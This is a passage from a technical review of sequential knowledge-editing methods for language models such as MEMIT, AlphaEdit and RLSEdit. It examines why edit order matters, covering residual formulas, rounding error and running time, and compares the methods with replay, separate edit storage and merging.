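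The earlier keys also seem to explain most of AlphaEdit's lead over MEMIT. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that MEMIT with the earlier keys scored 95.6% after 2,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3, about the same as the 94.5% Fang and colleagues reported for AlphaEdit.

Liu and colleagues disagree, classing AlphaEdit as history-regularised rather than batch-equivalent. They report that it failed within 2,000 edits made one at a time. Their formula for it is almost identical to the one Wang, Zhang and colleagues give in *The Labyrinth and the Thread*, but the residual differs. Liu and colleagues subtract the *original* layer's output from the target (v − W₀k), while Wang, Zhang and colleagues subtract the *current* output (v − Wk).

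This difference is enough to decide whether order matters. With C₀ still the identity matrix in the two-weight model, the history-regularised formula gives these weights:

| Residual | A then B | B then A |
|---|---|---|
| Against the original weights | (1.3, 1.6) | (1.73, 1.13) |
| Against the current weights | (1.2, 1.4) | (1.2, 1.4) |

The formula is exactly the batch-equivalent update when the residual is computed with the current weights. Fang and colleagues define AlphaEdit's residual this way, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues are right about the published formula. In the one-weight example, even the plain update would approach 1 instead of reaching 5,000 if each residual were measured against the current weight and the target stayed at 1.

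But Liu and colleagues' version may still describe how some editors behave in practice. Using the original residual has the same effect as setting each target to the current output plus the full original correction. Real editors also build their targets from the current output, and they will overshoot much as the formula predicts if the correction doesn't shrink when earlier edits have already made part of it.

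### Why AlphaEdit still declines

The residual resolves the disagreement between the formulas, but AlphaEdit's performance has also declined in other groups' tests. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) used the official code and found that performance was stable up to 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also weakened the models' general abilities and made them less likely to refuse unsafe requests.

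Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, made 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. AlphaEdit scored 66.8% on Llama-3 but 94.1% on Qwen2.5, so how much it declines depends heavily on the model.

One possible cause is the projection. The protected facts depend slightly on the directions that AlphaEdit treats as free, so each edit can slightly change the model's outputs for those facts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that the formula leaves out these changes, which add up over many edits.

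The projection probably isn't the whole cause. Liu and colleagues' batch-equivalent AlphaEdit keeps the projection, computes every target on the original model, and still stored 92.5% of 10,000 facts in Llama-3. MEMIT with the earlier keys has no projection, recomputes its targets as it goes, and scored 98.5% after 10,000 edits in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' test. These experiments used different settings and measures of success, but they suggest that the projection does the most harm when the targets also change. A direct test would run the official AlphaEdit code with fixed targets and with recomputed ones, changing nothing else.

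### When the keys and targets move

Order is guaranteed not to matter only if each edit's key and target stay the same no matter when the edit is applied. A developer can ensure this for a single layer by keeping the original model and computing every key and target from it. But most editing methods change several layers, and an edit to one layer alters the inputs to the next, so the keys stored for later layers become outdated.

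Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiments by treating each layer separately. They then made 10,000 edits to Qwen3 using the usual method, in which the layers depend on one another.

| Method | CounterFact edits | ZsRE edits |
|---|---|---|
| Joint fix | 92.1% | 91.3% |
| One at a time, targets from the original model | 89.7% | 88.8% |
| One at a time, targets from the current model | 93.8% | 98.3% |

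Fixed targets no longer matched the joint fix. Recomputing them gave better results than the joint fix, by 7 points on ZsRE, but each target then depended on the edits before it, so order could matter again. Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the test with the edits in a different order, so the size of any order effect is unknown.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also recomputed their targets, and say this caused only slight differences between sequential and joint editing. For MEMIT and AlphaEdit on CounterFact, the differences were under 2 points on Qwen2.5, but some were much larger on Llama-3. There, AlphaEdit's success on reworded questions was 93.9% after sequential editing and 77.1% after a joint fix, while its success on neighbouring facts was 68.6% after sequential editing and 87.4% after a joint fix. The two procedures therefore produced different models, although the theory treats them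 as equivalent.

Results from RLSEdit, an editor by Wang, Lyu and colleagues, show a similar gap. It minimises the total squared error on all edits so far, plus penalties for moving away from the original weights and for changing the outputs to be preserved. Its update uses the current residual and a running matrix like M, so it too should give the same result in any order if the keys and targets are fixed.

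After 10,000 edits to Llama-3, RLSEdit scored 89.9% on all of them, 81.3% on the first 4,000 and 71.2% on the first 500. If these figures use the same measure, it scored about 96% on the last 6,000. A true joint fix wouldn't score higher on recent edits unless the early ones happened to be harder. Outdated keys and targets plausibly explain the gap. RLSEdit still kept its early edits better than AlphaEdit, MEMIT, ROME or fine-tuning did.

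One-at-a-time edits also stop being equivalent to a joint edit when the editor trims each update. RECT, for example, keeps only the largest relative changes to the weights and discards the rest. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues kept 20% of each update, edit success after 2,000 edits was 60.1%. Carrying the discarded part forward into the next edit's equation raised edit success to 98.5%.

### Contradictory and dependent edits

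Sometimes a developer wants order to matter, such as when a later fix corrects an earlier one. Suppose fix A sets the target output for (1, 0) to 1, and a later correction changes it to 4. If both edits stay in the sums, the batch-equivalent result is w₁ = 1.67 in either order. Removing the outdated edit would raise w₁ to 2, which is as close to 4 as C₀ allows.

The solution is to remove the old edit by subtracting its key from M and its residual term from N. Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose a general formula for this, but it seems to contain an error. As printed, it subtracts the term for the *new* value, which leaves the model unchanged when an edit only replaces an old one. Subtracting the term for the old value gives the correct result, w₁ = 2. Their paper does this in a special case where the model has to remember only the latest batch.

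In that special case, all the latest edits on Llama-3 succeeded, and success on the discarded edits fell to 8.4%, close to the 7.9% before any editing. A developer who keeps each edit's key and residual could therefore withdraw a single edit without rebuilding the rest, provided the keys and targets stay fixed.

Two facts about the same person have nearly identical keys, so a program that looks for the edit to withdraw by matching keys alone might delete James's citizenship when it updates his team.

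Edits that build on one another, such as Markowitz and colleagues' edits about the prime minister and the prime minister's spouse, cause a different problem. A method that computes every target on the original model would compute the spouse edit while the model still had the wrong prime minister. The method doesn't depend on order, but it also prevents one edit from helping with the next.

### Rounding error and running time

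Computers store numbers with limited precision, so algebraically equal formulas can give different results after thousands of steps. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of running the batch-equivalent update on Qwen3.

| Calculation | After 2,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Update both the inverse of M and the weights at each step | 95.3% | 81.2% |
| Invert M afresh, but update the weights at each step | 96.9% | 88.2% |
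| Compute the weights afresh from M, N and the original weights | 97.6% | 91.3% |
| Joint fix | 97.6% | 91.3% |

The figures are success rates on CounterFact. Only the third calculation matched the joint fix, because the other two carry rounding errors from one edit to the next.

The least accurate calculation is also the fastest, taking about 9 hours for 10,000 edits to Llama-3, compared with 16 for MEMIT and 18 for AlphaEdit. The accurate version would probably take about as long as MEMIT and AlphaEdit, because inverting a matrix for each of five layers takes about 3 seconds per edit, which adds 8 to 10 hours.

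A developer could avoid most of that computation by updating the two sums after every edit but computing new weights only before a release. With a release after every 100 edits, 10,000 edits would need 100 rounds of inversion, which would take about 5 minutes. This works only if the keys and targets come from the original model, because then the sums don't depend on the versions in between. The sums also take up the same space regardless of the number of edits. For each edited layer of Llama-3, M needs about 0.8 GB and N about 0.2 GB.

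### Other ways to make order matter less

Batch-equivalent editing works only for editors with this kind of formula, so it can't be used for safety training or ordinary fine-tuning. Other methods are less exact but work for more kinds of fixes.

| Method | Main cost | Does order still matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the original model on all fixes | Every example, and a longer run each time | Only through shuffling |
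| Replay old examples with each new fix | Some or all old examples, and extra training | Less, but the model's history remains |
| Store edits separately | Extra memory and a way to find the right edit | Little, if edits don't share storage |
| Build fixes apart and merge them | A separate run for each fix | No, if the merge treats all fixes alike |

Retraining is the simplest method, but the compute it needs depends on how often the developer does it. With 100 equal fixes, retraining on the full list after every new one means training on 5,050 fixes in total. Retraining after every tenth fix reduces this to 550. Retraining on many fixes together also isn't always better. In Yang and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on one edit at a time worked better than on large batches.

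*Replay* trains the current model on a mix of old and new examples. In a linear model with compatible fixes, replaying all the old examples until every fix works gives exactly the joint fix, whatever the order. Each round projects the current weights onto the set of weights that satisfy every fix so far. Each round's set lies inside the previous one, so projecting onto them in turn ends at the same point as projecting the original weights directly onto the last set.

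Deep networks don't have this guarantee. Mutlu's image classifiers still made different mistakes after long training on all ten digits, and Dohare and colleagues' classifier ended up performing worse than one trained from scratch, even though it kept training on the old classes. Replaying only a few examples takes much less compute and can restore a lot of what was lost, as the short safety stages did, but it protects only what those examples cover.

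Storing edits separately leaves the model's original weights unchanged. MEMOIR adds a memory to the model and assigns different edits to different parts of that memory, so the edits interfere less with each other. Liu and colleagues compared MEMOIR with their own method and other storage methods after 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3.

| Method | Edited facts | Reworded questions | Unrelated questions | Memory |
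|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-equivalent AlphaEdit | 92.5% | 71.4% | 20.8% | 36 GB |
| MEMOIR | 78.1% | 40.2% | 21.5% | 39 GB |
| WISE | 97.2% | 22.5% | 15.8% | 37 GB |
| GRACE | 100.0% | 13.8% | 21.6% | 36 GB |

GRACE doesn't change the original weights, so its 21.6% on unrelated questions is probably close to the unedited model's score. Compared with that score, MEMOIR and batch-equivalent AlphaEdit did little damage. MEMOIR's weakness was finding the right edit when the question was reworded.

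GRACE scored 100% here but only 1.5% in Yang and colleagues' test on Llama-2, where the model had to write its whole answer unaided. The models and questions differed, but much of the gap probably comes from how each team measured success. The batch-equivalent editor might also score much lower in a test like theirs.

Merging also gives the same result in any order, because the developer builds every fix from the same original model and then adds up the changes. But the result usually differs from the joint fix. In the two-weight model, fix A alone gives (1, 0) and fix B alone gives (2, 2). Adding them gives (3, 2), with outputs of 3 and 5 where the fixes require 1 and 4. Averaging them gives outputs of 1.5 and 2.5. Merging misses the required outputs because it solves for each fix separately, whereas batch-equivalent editing combines the equations before solving them.

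More careful merging can reduce this interference. SafePatching, a 2024 method for making chat models safer, builds one change to strengthen refusals of harmful requests and another to reduce refusals of harmless ones, then merges the two. Neither change comes first, so neither has the advantage of being most recent. But they still pull the model in opposite directions, and the developer has to decide how much of each to keep.
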